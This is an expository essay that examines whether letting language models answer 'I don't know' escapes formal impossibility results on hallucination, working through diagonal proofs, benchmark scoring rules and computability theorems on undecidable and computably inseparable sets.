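# Whether abstention escapes formal impossibility results on hallucination

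## What the theorems claim and what it means to abstain

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of writing, that takes text as input and returns text. Such programs sometimes produce fluent, confident statements that are false, which researchers call hallucinations. Most work on the problem is experimental. Engineers change the training data or give the model a search engine, then count the errors again. Nobody can test every possible question, so counting cannot show that the errors are gone for good, and some computer scientists have therefore looked for proofs.

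Researchers seem to disagree flatly about whether hallucination is inevitable. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves a theorem about every computable language model, meaning every model that a computer program can implement, and concludes that nobody can eliminate hallucination from real ones. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web page announcing a paper by researchers at the company and at Georgia Tech, lists the inevitability of hallucinations among common misconceptions and responds, "They are not, because language models can abstain when uncertain."

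Both sides accept that a system can avoid every false answer by abstaining, so their positions are closer than their headlines suggest. Xu and colleagues grant, late in their paper, that a model which never answers never hallucinates, and that a model may output "I don't know" any number of times before it first answers something. They claim that once it answers a question outside its training data, there is some possible set of facts on which the answer is wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the paper behind OpenAI's page, call hallucinations inevitable only for base models, which are language models after pretraining and before any further training. To show that other systems can avoid them, they describe a program that has a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. The two sides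 still disagree about whether abstaining counts as success and how much such a system can still answer.

### Soundness and coverage

From here on, a hallucination is a false definite assertion, and an abstention is an explicit output, such as "I don't know", that gives no answer to the question asked. A system is sound if it never gives a false definite answer. Its coverage is the set or share of questions to which it gives a definite answer.

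Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, makes these ideas precise for yes-or-no questions. Given a set A of natural numbers, q(x) is the question "Is x in A?" for each number x. The system is a function F that returns Yes, No or Abstain.

- F is sound for A if F(q(x)) = Yes only when x is in A, and F(q(x)) = No only when x is not in A.
- F covers a set D of numbers if F(q(x)) is Yes or No for every x in D.

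A sound system that covers D therefore answers every question about D correctly. For instance, let A be the prime numbers, and let F return No for every even number above 2 and Abstain for all other numbers. F is sound and covers the even numbers above 2, but it never identifies a prime.

If F always returns Abstain, it is sound for every set A but covers nothing, so proving only that soundness is possible settles very little. The interesting quantity is how large D can be while F stays sound.

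The database with the calculator does somewhat better than a system that never answers, but not everyone considers that enough. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (Bowen Xu, 2025) argues that an intelligent machine should answer more than what it has memorised. If someone tells it that 1+1=2 and that x\*2=x+x, it should be able to answer 1\*2. That is a fair demand, but the example does not show that answering more questions requires risking error, because a sound system could deduce the answer from the two given facts. The harder cases are questions whose answers do not follow from anything the system has.

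A program that always abstains can also outscore language models. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, took results published in 2024 for eight models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and rescored them with one point for a right answer, zero for an abstention and minus one for a wrong answer. Always abstaining would score zero, and all eight models scored below that. The best, OpenAI's o1-preview, got 42.7% right and 48.1% wrong, for a score of −5.4 per hundred questions.

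Let c be the number of right answers, w the number of wrong ones, and λ the penalty for a wrong answer. The score c − λw is positive exactly when c/(c+w), the share of definite answers that are correct, is greater than λ/(1+λ). With λ = 1, a model must be right more than half the time when it answers for a positive score, and o1-preview was right 47% of the time.

Those models are old, but newer ones have the same difficulty when errors are penalized more heavily. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) put SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and stated the scoring rule in the prompt. Under rules equivalent to losing 3 or 9 points for each error, all four scored below zero without an added error-reduction step, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. Always abstaining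 would still not be useful, but under those penalties a user would have lost more from the models' wrong answers than they gained from the right ones.

### Three ways to count "I don't know"

Suppose a model answers five of ten questions correctly and one wrongly, and outputs "I don't know" for the other four. Its coverage is six in ten and its accuracy when answering is five in six. Whether it made one error or five depends on whether the definition of error used in a proof includes abstentions.

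One choice is to count "I don't know" as an error. Xu and colleagues do this by using a ground-truth function that gives each input exactly one correct output and counting any other output as a mismatch. The model then has five errors. It would still have five if it had abstained on the question it got wrong, because abstaining instead of answering wrongly doesn't reduce the error count under this definition. A system that always abstains has ten errors out of ten. Bowen Xu objects that "I don't know" does differ from the ground truth but should not simply count as wrong, and he is clearly right if hallucination means a false assertion. Many benchmarks nonetheless score it no better than a wrong answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for abstaining.

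Allowing several correct outputs does not by itself remove the issue. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, give each input a set of acceptable outputs and count any output outside it as a hallucination. They prove that for some choice of non-empty sets, every language model hallucinates on infinitely many inputs. A program that always outputs "I don't know" is a language model by their definition, so it too must hallucinate on infinitely many inputs. The sets in their theorem must therefore leave out "I don't know" on those inputs.

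Another choice is the forced-answer setting, which leaves abstention out of the formal model, so a system can return only Yes or No. Imamura records the standard result that if no program can decide membership of A, then every computable system restricted to Yes and No is unsound for A. The ten-question record above could not arise in this setting because it includes four abstentions. Replacing them with definite answers would leave between one and five errors, or three on average if the replacements were coin flips. Deleting the four questions would instead give one error in six, but that figure covers only the answered questions and doesn't show how many the model skipped.

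Finally, a proof can treat "I don't know" as a valid response. Kalai and colleagues count it as valid alongside the correct answer, so the model has one error in ten, with abstentions included in the denominator. The error rate falls each time the model abstains instead of answering wrongly, and it reaches zero if the model always abstains. A lower bound on errors here therefore needs another condition that rules out always abstaining. The bound from Kalai and colleagues includes a term for calibration to the training text, which means that the probability the model gives to a certain set of outputs has to match their frequency in the training distribution.

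| Treatment of "I don't know" | Errors with 5 right, 1 wrong, 4 abstentions | Errors if the model also abstains on the wrong one | Errors if it always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as an error | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Outside the model, so a Yes or No must replace it | 1 to 5 | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 |
| Counts as valid | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Counting abstentions as errors can reverse a comparison between models. On SimpleQA, OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22% of questions, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%, while the older o4-mini was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. If abstentions count as errors, the older model is slightly better, with an error rate of 76% against 78%. If they count as valid responses, the newer model is much better, with an error rate of 26% against 75%.

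### Replies that only look like abstention

An explicit "I don't know" is the simple case of abstention. It is a claim about the system, which might be untrue, but it cannot be a false answer to the question because it doesn't offer an answer.

A refusal is caused by a policy rather than by ignorance. A model may decline to explain how to make a poison even though it would have explained it correctly. A refusal that makes no further claims cannot violate soundness, so the mathematics does not distinguish it from an abstention caused by ignorance, but anyone measuring coverage should. Ravikumar separates policy refusals from abstentions caused by low confidence and wants benchmarks to count only the latter when scoring capability, because following a strict policy does not mean a model knows less.

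A program that never halts gives no output, and a user who is still waiting cannot tell whether an answer will come. Imamura distinguishes this from abstention for a mathematical reason. Suppose two sets have no members in common, and a program can list the members of each. A procedure can run both lists side by side, return Yes if x appears on the first, return No if x appears on the second, and run forever if x appears on neither. It never errs, and it answers every question about members of the two sets. But it may not be possible to turn its endless runs into explicit abstentions, because nothing during a run may indicate that it will never end. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a model halts on every input.

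Hedged answers are harder to classify. Kalai and colleagues repeatedly use the example of a birthday that falls in autumn, for which a model had produced three different wrong dates. "Sometime in autumn" would have been true but would not have given the date, while "sometime in spring" would have been hedged and false. A vague reply can thus be a hallucination, and whether it also counts as an abstention depends on how precise an answer the question required. They admit that correct, incorrect and "I don't know" are incomplete categories. Ravikumar points out that on SimpleQA a grader applies the label "not attempted" to free text, and the model does not select it as a separate action.

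The reply most easily mistaken for an abstention is a substantive claim that a question has no answer. Suzuki and colleagues discuss the continuum hypothesis, the statement that no infinite set is larger than the whole numbers and smaller than the real numbers. The usual axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, neither prove nor refute it, so a model that reports this answers correctly and informatively. But the same reply to the question whether there are infinitely many primes would be false, since ZFC proves that there are. A system that says "this cannot be proved" whenever it is stuck is therefore not sound. Bowen Xu treats such claims and admissions of inability alike when he suggests that models can escape unsolvable problems by answering either "Any answer is wrong for this question" or "I am not able to solve that", but only the second is safe as a default.

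### Worst cases and rates

The theorems also differ in what they claim about errors. Xu and colleagues prove a worst-case existence theorem: for every computable model, there is a computable ground-truth function on which the model errs for infinitely many inputs. The proof constructs this function for a given model, so different models may need different functions. The proof does not show that the function resembles the questions people ask, or how often a user would encounter an error.

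Infinitely many errors can still be very rare. If the possible inputs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and input n turns up with probability 1/2ⁿ, then a model that fails on every input after the twentieth fails on infinitely many, but a user meets a failure with probability 1/2²⁰, about one in a million. Suzuki and colleagues build on this point to prove that suitable training can push the probability of hallucination as close to zero as anyone likes, given good enough data, enough of it, and prior knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be. They infer that when a deployed model hallucinates, the cause is its data or its algorithms, not a limit set by computability theory. "Enough" data may be far more than anyone could collect, so their result is also about what is possible in principle. Bowen Xu adds that real models accept inputs of limited length, so the number of possible inputs is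 finite and a model cannot fail on infinitely many of them. That is correct, but there are still far too many inputs for anyone to store all the answers.

A bound on a rate, by contrast, gives a minimum for how often a system errs when questions come from a stated distribution. Kalai and colleagues use birthdays as an example. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear there exactly once, one should expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Such a bound bears directly on what users will see, because it already accounts for how rare the bad inputs are. But the minimum falls as the model departs from calibration to the training text, and a model that abstains on every birthday can depart far enough to bring the minimum to zero.

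## The diagonal proof, which counts "I don't know" as an error

Suzuki and colleagues note that journalists and Wikipedia have cited the proof by Xu and colleagues as evidence of a fundamental limit on language models. The proof uses diagonalization, a technique that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Diagonalization takes a list of objects and constructs a new object that differs from each of them in at least one place, so the new object cannot be on the list.

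Xu and colleagues put all finite strings of text in a fixed order, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and use these definitions:

- A language model h is a total computable function. For every input string s, it halts and returns an output string h(s).
- A ground-truth function f, also total and computable, gives every input s exactly one correct output f(s).
- The model hallucinates with respect to f if h(s) ≠ f(s) for at least one s.

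They acknowledge that hallucination in this sense no longer has anything to do with factual correctness in the real world.

The model learns from the pairs (s₀, f(s₀)), (s₁, f(s₁)) and so on. The pairs are error-free and unlimited in number, but training must stop at some point. The model's state after n pairs is h[n], so h[0] is the untrained model. The results cover any program that learns from examples and always halts, not only neural networks. The question is whether training can produce, for every f, a state that matches f on every input. If f never returns "I don't know", a model that abstains even once fails.

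### A table with one abstaining model

Theorem 1 concerns the models that some algorithm P can prove to halt on every input. It is restricted to these models because no program can list all total computable functions. Suppose a program could list them, treated here as functions on numbers, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on. Then g(i) = hᵢ(i) + 1 would be total and computable but would differ from every function on the list. With P, a program can list the models. Each model has infinitely many states, so Xu and colleagues merge all the models' states into one list.

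Suppose the first three inputs are yes-or-no questions, and the first three states on the list give the outputs below, with State 1 always abstaining.

| | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 0 | **Yes** | No | No |
| State 1 | I don't know | **I don't know** | I don't know |
| State 2 | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| Ground truth f | No | Yes | Yes |

We build f by changing each entry on the diagonal, shown in bold. Yes becomes No, and anything else becomes Yes. State 0 is then wrong on s₀, and State 2 is wrong on s₂. State 1's output on s₁ is "I don't know", which is a mismatch because f(s₁) is Yes, a different string. Continuing this way gives every state on the infinite list at least one mismatch, which proves Theorem 1.

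The proof requires only that the strings differ, whatever they mean. In one example from Xu and colleagues, f(sᵢ) is the string that comes after the model's output in the fixed order. If that string were "I don't know", abstaining would be the only correct output.

Theorem 2 drops P and applies to any list of models that a program can produce. It also increases the number of mismatches by making f(sᵢ) differ from the output of every state from State 0 to State i on sᵢ, rather than from just one output. A suitable string for f(sᵢ) always exists, because there are infinitely many strings and only finitely many to avoid. State k therefore has a mismatch on sₖ and every later input.

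For Theorem 3, Xu and colleagues apply the same construction to the successive states h[0], h[1], h[2] and so on of a single model. They conclude that for every computable model there is a computable f such that each state differs from f on infinitely many inputs. Defining f this way is not circular, even though the states are trained on f, because state h[i] has been trained only on f(s₀) to f(sᵢ₋₁), which the construction fixes before it reaches sᵢ.

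No diagonal argument is needed for a model that always abstains. Let f return Yes for every input. The model never returns Yes, so by the definition it "hallucinates" on every input, although it makes no claims.

### What remains when abstaining is not an error

If an output counts as an error only when it is neither f(s) nor "I don't know", a model that always abstains makes no errors, whatever f is. This model is a counterexample to Theorem 3, which covers every computable model. It is also a counterexample to Theorem 2, because a program can produce a list that includes it, and to Theorem 1, as long as P can prove that a program that prints one fixed sentence halts. A corollary that no computable model can prevent itself from hallucinating is also false, because a model can avoid hallucinating by never answering.

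The construction still proves a limit on coverage. If the f from Theorem 3 is also required never to return "I don't know", then state h[n] differs from f on every question outside the state's training data, either by abstaining or by answering falsely. A state that is sound for this f must therefore abstain on every question it did not see in training.

A model that memorizes its training data reaches exactly this limit. It returns the stored answer to each of the n training questions and "I don't know" to everything else, so it is sound for every possible f. Abstention therefore escapes the theorem about errors, but in the worst case the model can safely answer only its training questions.

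### Answering one unseen question

Xu and colleagues concede that a model is safe while it keeps abstaining, which implies a narrower and more sensible notion of hallucination than their own definition. They claim that when the model first answers an unseen question, its answer is false in some formal world, meaning a complete set of inputs with their correct outputs.

The claim is easy to prove for a single trained state. Suppose h[n] has learned from n pairs that agree with f, and that it gives a definite answer y to an input s* outside those pairs.

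1. If y ≠ f(s*), the answer is already false and there is nothing left to show.
2. If y = f(s*), define a new function g that equals f on every input except s*, and let g(s*) be some other definite answer.
3. The function g is computable, because a program for it needs only one extra line to handle s*.
4. Since s* is not in the training data, g agrees with f on every training pair. The same training procedure therefore produces the same state, which still answers y.
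5. In the world of g, that answer is false.

Suppose a model has learned that 1+1=2 and 2+2=4, and correctly answers 6 when asked for 3+3. Another function agrees with addition everywhere except at 3+3, where it returns 7. If that function defined the correct answers, the model's 6 would count as a hallucination. This is the problem of induction, that no finite set of observations logically settles the next case. The argument is correct, but it applies to any system that goes beyond its evidence, including a careful person, and it guarantees only one false answer, which further training could correct.

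Xu and colleagues also consider a less artificial case, in which f describes an ordering of strings, such as a ranking of films. At stage n, the model has learned the order of the first 2n strings and is asked whether one of the next two comes before the other. The construction then puts those two strings in the opposite order from the model's answer. The resulting ordering is computable, and the model has answered one question about it wrongly at every stage. But the proof covers only the answers "yes" and "no". If the model outputs "I don't know", the construction can put the strings in either order, and the model has made no false claim.

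They also ask a harder question, which is whether an ordering of this kind has a first element, like the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, or extends endlessly in both directions, like the integers. They show that for every model there is an ordering about which it answers wrongly at infinitely many stages of training. Any finite set of examples fits both kinds of ordering, so the only sound policy on this question is to always abstain.

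In an experiment on orderings, however, Xu and colleagues did not apply their own definition strictly. They gave five models examples of an unfamiliar relation between strings of a's and b's, then asked whether further statements about it were true, false or unknown. In one version, at least one of the strings in each statement did not appear in the examples, and they reasonably accepted "unknown" as a success if the model gave it for every statement. Under the formal definition, where f always returns true or false, the same output would have been a hallucination. All five models failed anyway, often by answering "unknown" to a statement and "true" to its reverse. The tests ran between December 2023 and May 2024, so they are weak evidence about current models.

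### Choosing the facts after the model

The construction starts from a finished training procedure and then chooses the facts, f, to contradict its outputs. Each model may therefore need its own f, so Theorem 3 does not show that there is a single f on which every model fails. Similarly, an examiner who writes the answer key after reading a candidate's paper can ensure that the candidate fails, but another candidate could get full marks with the same key.

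For every fixed computable f, the program that computes f is a model with no mismatches. (No such program exists for undecidable questions, which are the ones Imamura studies.) We may not know which program it is, and ordinary training may never find it, but Theorem 3 does not rule it out. The theorem also does not apply when f must come from a suitably restricted class of functions, and Xu and colleagues prove that some learners can become free of mismatches on such classes.

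Theorems 1 and 2 are stronger in this respect because they use one f for a whole list of models, so the program that computes f is not on the list. For example, if the list contains only models that finish within a certain time, computing f takes longer than that.

Xu and colleagues use time limits to identify tasks that do not depend on the model, and I find these tasks more convincing than the diagonal f.

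A model that always finishes in polynomial time (for example, time proportional to the square or cube of its input's length) cannot list all strings of m letters over a two-letter alphabet for every m, because there are 2ᵐ of them. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, such a model also cannot always tell whether some of a given set of integers add up to a target number.

But a model that runs out of time can abstain instead of giving a false answer. For the second task, a program can search until its time limit, return Yes if it finds a suitable subset, return No if it has tried them all without finding one, and otherwise abstain. This program is sound, and the time limit reduces only its coverage. For the first task, a program can print the list when m is small and abstain when m is large.

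Xu and colleagues tested the listing task on the same five models and counted a run as successful only if the output contained all the strings and no others, so abstaining would have counted as a failure. GPT-4 Turbo listed all 64 strings of six letters over a two-letter alphabet but not all 128 strings of seven. Xu and colleagues present this as consistent with the theory, though they also call the failure surprising. Exponential growth cannot explain it, because the longer list takes only 896 characters, far fewer than the model could output.

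They also exempt from Theorem 3 any model that receives information about f beyond input-output pairs. This matters because the five-step proof changes f at s* while everything the model has seen stays the same. If someone has told the model that f is addition, g is ruled out. If the model looks up s* in a reliable reference work, a change to f(s*) changes what it reads. A tool that carries no information about f doesn't help, because the model and the tool together are just another computable function.

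### Several acceptable outputs

Replacing the single correct output with a set of acceptable outputs, as Suzuki and colleagues do, does not avoid the problem. Their Theorem 8 even reverses the order of choice in Theorem 3, since a single function F₀, which assigns such a set to each input, works against all computable models at once.

The proof can use a list of all computable models because it does not require F₀ to be computable. Programs can be numbered, so such a list h₁, h₂, h₃, … exists mathematically, even though no program can print it. For each input sᵢ, the proof picks the first string that differs from the outputs of h₁ to hᵢ and makes it the only acceptable output under F₀. Model hₖ then hallucinates on sₖ and every later input. If F₀ were computable, the program computing it would be on the list, and its output on some inputs would have to differ from itself.

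The definition allows many acceptable outputs, but the proof uses sets that contain only one. The program that always outputs "I don't know" has some position k on the list, and from sₖ onward the construction excludes that output.

If every set had to contain "I don't know", the theorem would be false, but coverage would again be limited. If "I don't know" is added to each set in the proof, hₖ is still wrong whenever it gives a definite answer to sₖ or any later input. There is therefore a single world in which every sound computable model can give definite answers to only finitely many questions.

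Their reply about the continuum hypothesis is a substantive answer, so it is not the missing abstention. They use it only to argue that the set of acceptable outputs never has to be empty.

The way they count abstentions also affects their positive result, that enough good data can make hallucinations arbitrarily rare. The algorithm in their proof, which they call Rote Memorizer, stores its training pairs and returns the stored output for any input it has seen and an empty string for any other. They count the empty string as a hallucination unless it is an acceptable output for that input. If it counts as an abstention instead, the algorithm never gives a false answer, because they assume that every output in the training data is acceptable. More data then only makes the algorithm abstain less often, because it has stored more of the inputs that users give it.

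The amount of data the proof requires for that coverage grows exponentially with the length of the inputs. With 27 characters, there are already more than 200 trillion strings of length ten. Suzuki and colleagues prove that no other algorithm can avoid exponential growth in the worst case, though their lower bound counts wrong answers and abstentions together. They do not recommend using Rote Memorizer, and they conclude that realistic guarantees will need assumptions about natural language.

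### Restatements from 2025

Several papers from 2025 repeat the diagonal argument, and none of the formal versions among them treats abstention as a separate case. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) restates Theorem 3 and its corollary about self-prevention, and concludes that the goal must change from eliminating hallucinations to reducing and managing them. That conclusion doesn't follow for false assertions, because a model can eliminate them by abstaining, though it then answers fewer questions.

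Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, simplify the construction by fixing two outputs, a default and an alternative. The correct output on the diagonal is the alternative if the model returns the default, and the default if it returns anything else. An abstention counts as "anything else" (unless the default is itself "I don't know") and is therefore wrong. When they discuss undecidable questions, they rightly distinguish refusing to answer, which "reveals incompleteness", from attempting an answer, which leads to hallucination, but their theorems do not include this distinction.

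Their proofs also contain two slips. They claim that a program can list all computable models, which the argument with g(i) = hᵢ(i) + 1 rules out, but their theorem needs only a list that a program can produce. They also try to show that each model makes infinitely many errors by assigning input k to model k mod (k+1), the remainder when k is divided by k+1. That remainder is always k, so each model gets only one input on which it must fail. Assigning inputs to models in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, ..., where every number appears infinitely often, would repair the proof.

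In *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, Shi, Xi and colleagues (2025) consider models that assign a probability to each possible output, and measure hallucination by the total probability of the incorrect ones. On the diagonal, they count every output as correct except the model's most likely one. If that output is "I don't know", abstaining is the only mistake, and any other string is correct, even nonsense. If it is an answer instead, "I don't know" is correct. The proof also guarantees only a small amount of hallucination, since with a million possible outputs, the probability of the incorrect one could be as low as one in a million.

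Shi and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a request to generate a sentence that the model cannot generate. They call silence or refusal "a failure to complete the task". A model that stays silent does fail the task, but it has not told the user anything false.

The informal account in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to separating abstention from hallucination. It starts from the same result, that no computable model can reproduce every computable ground truth, but calls the failures hallucinations "when the model still produces an answer". Under that wording, a model that abstains does not hallucinate, and the paper's conclusion that hallucination probably can't be eliminated completely applies only to models that must always answer.

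## Undecidable questions with abstention allowed

Xu and colleagues choose the facts after the model, so different models may fail on different facts. For some problems, the facts are fixed and every program still gets some of them wrong or leaves them unanswered. The best-known example is the halting problem, deciding whether any given computer program eventually stops or runs forever. Every program does one or the other, so each question has a correct answer, but Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can answer all of these questions correctly.

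Imamura begins with the forced-answer setting, where any computable system must give a false answer about a non-computable set A, meaning one whose membership no program can decide. It must even give infinitely many false answers. If there were only finitely many, adding a list of corrections to the system would produce a program that decides A. (Nobody has to know the list. It is enough that one exists.)

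A system that may also return Abstain can be sound, but if it is computable, it must then abstain on infinitely many questions about A. If it abstained on only finitely many, adding a finite list of the missing answers would produce a program that decides A, contradicting A's undecidability.

### A question the system must leave open

That argument shows that the abstentions exist but doesn't identify any of them. For the halting problem, we can construct one. Let F be a computable system that always returns Yes, No or Abstain when given a question of the form "Does program p halt?" Now write a program p that does the following:

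1. It obtains a copy of its own text. (Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result, guarantees that such a program exists.)
2. It runs F on the question "Does p halt?"
3. It halts if F returns No, and loops forever if F returns anything else.

If F returns No, p halts, and if F returns Yes, p loops, so either answer is false. A sound F must therefore return Abstain, in which case p loops and the true answer is No. Anyone who knows that F is sound can work out that the answer is No, but F cannot return No without making it false.

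Let F₁ be a system that returns No for p and otherwise copies F. F₁ is sound and answers one more question than F. But p runs F, not F₁, and applying the same construction to F₁ gives a new program p₁, which runs F₁ and on which F₁ must abstain. Adding the correct answer for p₁ gives F₂, which must abstain on another program built the same way. This process can improve any computable sound system.

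### No best sound system

The standard source for this argument is the logician Emil Post's 1944 lecture, *Recursively Enumerable Sets of Positive Integers and Their Decision Problems*. Post considers all programs that generate sets of positive integers, in a fixed order B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on, and statements of the form "n is in the set generated by B". Running B will eventually confirm any such statement that is true, but recognising the false ones is difficult.

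Suppose a program produces a list L that contains only false statements of this kind. Post uses L to build a set S₀, adding n whenever the statement "n is in the set generated by Bₙ" appears on L. A program can generate S₀, so some Bᵥ generates it. The statement "v is in the set generated by Bᵥ" therefore means that v is in S₀.

- If the statement were on L, it would be false, because everything on L is false. But its appearance on L would also put v into S₀ and make it true. It is therefore not on L.
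- Since it is not on L, nothing ever puts v into S₀. The statement is false, and L has missed it.

Post adds that one can use the program for L to find the missing statement and add it to the list, but the longer list will miss another. Automating the additions doesn't help, because a program that makes all of them produces another list, which also misses a statement. His version also covers systems that run forever on some questions, since he requires only that a program can list the statements the system rejects.

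Post concluded that mathematical thinking "is, and must remain, essentially creative", and he named sets with this property creative sets. Logicians now call the complement of such a set productive. But his proof doesn't show that people can do something programs cannot, because finding the missing statement is itself mechanical. It also works only if L contains no true statements, and Post admits he has no general method for checking that.

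No undecidable set has a best computable sound system, because any such system abstains on some question, and hard-coding the correct answer to that question makes it better. Creative sets are special because a program can find the next answer to add.

Post's simple sets are the opposite case. A program can list the members of a simple set, and infinitely many numbers are outside it, but no program can list infinitely many of those numbers without also listing a member. Post builds such a set, S, by running all the programs B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on, and adding to S the first number greater than 2i that each Bᵢ generates, if there is one. S therefore contains a member of every infinite set that a program can generate. But at most n of the first 2n+2 numbers are in S, so infinitely many numbers are outside it.

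If S is simple, a sound computable system can answer No to "Is n in S?" for only finitely many n, even though No is correct for infinitely many n. One can add more correct No answers by hand, but the total will still be finite.

### Two sets that no program can separate

In the halting example, the system abstains on a program that runs forever, so nobody could have found the answer just by running it. Imamura's main theorem shows that a sound system must also fail to answer some questions that running a program would settle.

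Number all programs and define two sets:

- A contains every e for which program e outputs 0 on input e.
- B contains every e for which program e outputs 1 on input e.

No number is in both sets, and a program can list the members of each. If program e outputs something else or runs forever on input e, then e is in neither. A set C separates A from B if it contains all of A and none of B. Two sets are computably inseparable if no computable set separates them.

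In the lecture notes *Recursion Theory*, Hofstra (2007) gives a short proof that A and B are inseparable.

1. Suppose that a computable set C separates A from B.
2. Write a program that returns 1 for every number in C and 0 for every other number. This program has a number, e.
3. If e is in C, program e outputs 1 on input e, so e is in B. But C contains nothing from B.
4. If e is not in C, program e outputs 0 on input e, so e is in A. But C contains all of A.

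Both cases are impossible, so there is no such C.

Imamura connects this to abstention with a lemma. Suppose F returns Yes for every member of A and No for every member of B, and let S_F be the set of numbers for which F returns Yes. S_F contains all of A and none of B, so it separates them. If F is computable, so is S_F, because we can test any number by running F and checking whether it returns Yes.

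Let A and B be disjoint, computably inseparable sets, where a program can list the members of each. Let S be a set that contains all of A and none of B, and suppose the questions are about membership in S. If a computable system always returns Yes, No or Abstain and never answers wrongly, it must abstain on at least one member of A or B.

We can take A as the separating set, so the question is "Does program e output 0 on input e?" (Imamura's statement requires a separating set whose non-members a program can list, but the proof doesn't use that condition.) The correct answer is Yes for every member of A and No for every member of B, and anyone can find it by running program e and waiting. But a sound system must abstain on infinitely many of these questions, because if there were only finitely many gaps, we could again fill them with a list.

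The proof uses nothing about F outside A and B, so allowing abstentions there does not help, and neither would allowing false answers. *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines* (Aaronson, 2011) describes an equivalent task called the Consistent Guessing Problem. The input is a program that may accept, reject or run forever. A solver must accept if the program accepts and reject if it rejects. If the program runs forever, the solver may accept or reject, but it must halt.

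Consistent guessing is more lenient than the halting problem, since no answer about an endless program counts as wrong. *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, proves that it is strictly easier. Even a program that could consult a perfect guesser would not always be able to solve the halting problem. But no program can solve consistent guessing either, so Imamura's limit can apply even to questions easier than the halting problem.

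Imamura claims no new theorem of computability theory and calls the result an immediate consequence of inseparability. The paper restates an old fact as a limit on coverage, which is useful because the proofs by Xu and colleagues and by Suzuki and colleagues do not distinguish abstentions from false answers.

### Provable and refutable sentences

The same limit applies to mathematical questions. A formal theory consists of axioms, which a program can list, and rules for deriving sentences from them. A sentence is provable if the theory derives it and refutable if the theory derives its negation. In a consistent theory, no sentence is both. If a consistent theory is strong enough for the Gödel–Rosser incompleteness theorem, as the usual axioms of arithmetic are, its provable and refutable sentences are computably inseparable. Imamura cites a 1958 paper by Raymond Smullyan for this result.

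No computable system that always halts can return Yes for every provable sentence and No for every refutable one, even if it may abstain on all the others. This follows from combining the lemma with an argument from Aaronson. Suppose F were such a system for some theory, and take any program M.

1. Run F on the sentence "M accepts".
2. If M accepts, a complete record of its run provides a proof that it does, so the sentence is provable and F returns Yes.
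3. If M rejects, the record provides a refutation, so F returns No.
4. If M runs forever, F still returns something. Treat Abstain as No.

F would then solve the Consistent Guessing Problem, which is impossible. Aaronson uses a similar argument to prove Rosser's theorem that a theory of this kind cannot be both consistent and complete (able to prove or refute every sentence). If a theory were both, a program could search through all proofs until it found a proof or a refutation of "M accepts". A 1967 textbook by Kleene contains basically the same argument, and Aaronson credited it after a reader pointed this out.

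F may abstain on every sentence that a theory neither proves nor refutes, such as the continuum hypothesis in ZFC, so those sentences cause no trouble. The trouble comes from sentences that have a proof or a refutation. A long enough search would find it, but F has no general way to determine how long to search. If a program could calculate, from any sentence, a maximum length for its shortest proof or refutation, F could check everything up to that length and then safely abstain. The theorem implies that no such program exists.

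A sound computable system must abstain on infinitely many sentences that the theory settles, so it would be wrong infinitely often if it output "the theory does not settle this" instead of abstaining.

Some theories escape the limit because a program can decide them. Imamura gives two examples. Presburger arithmetic is about whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, and it can express that every number is either even or one more than an even number. The theory of real closed fields is about the real numbers with both addition and multiplication, and it can express that every cubic equation has a real solution. For each theory, an algorithm can correctly answer every question that the theory settles. Both theories are complete, so the algorithm never has to abstain. A language model might still answer these questions incorrectly, as Imamura notes, but undecidability would not be the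 reason.

### Running forever instead of abstaining

The theorem covers only systems that always halt. A procedure that may run forever can answer correctly on all of A and B by running program e on input e and waiting. Abstaining after a fixed time limit would guarantee that it halts but would lose some answers that take longer.

The loss of coverage can be very small. *Dense Computability, Upper Cones, and Minimal Pairs* (Astor, Hirschfeldt and Jockusch, 2018) compares procedures that may run forever with procedures that must either answer correctly or halt and signal that they have no answer. It traces the second kind to work by Meyer and Lynch in the 1970s. Meyer had asked what fraction of logical sentences a program could classify as valid or invalid.

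Astor and colleagues measure coverage by density, which is the share of the first n numbers that belong to a set as n goes to infinity. If that share does not converge, they use its lower limit. They prove that if a sound procedure covers a set of density d, even if it runs forever on some questions, then for every ε > 0 there is a sound procedure that always halts and covers a set of density at least d − ε.

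For example, suppose that questions come in blocks, each twice as long as the last, and that the share of a block that the procedure eventually answers approaches 90% as the blocks get longer. A new program can run the procedure on all the questions in a block in parallel, stop once it has answered 89% of them, and abstain on the rest. The procedure will reach 89% on all but the first few blocks, and the program can abstain on those blocks entirely. In the long run, the program always halts and answers about one percentage point fewer of the questions than the procedure does. But its designer has to know the 90% figure, and the theorem does not provide a way to find it.

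The loss is sometimes unavoidable. *Generic Computability, Turing Degrees, and Asymptotic Density* (Jockusch and Schupp, 2010) proves that a program can list the members of some set C of density 1 that has no computable subset of density 1. A procedure that lists C and returns Yes when n appears correctly answers "Is n in C?" for a set of density 1. A sound system that always halts can answer 99% or 99.9% of the questions, but never a set of density 1, because the numbers for which it returned Yes would then form a computable subset of C with density 1.

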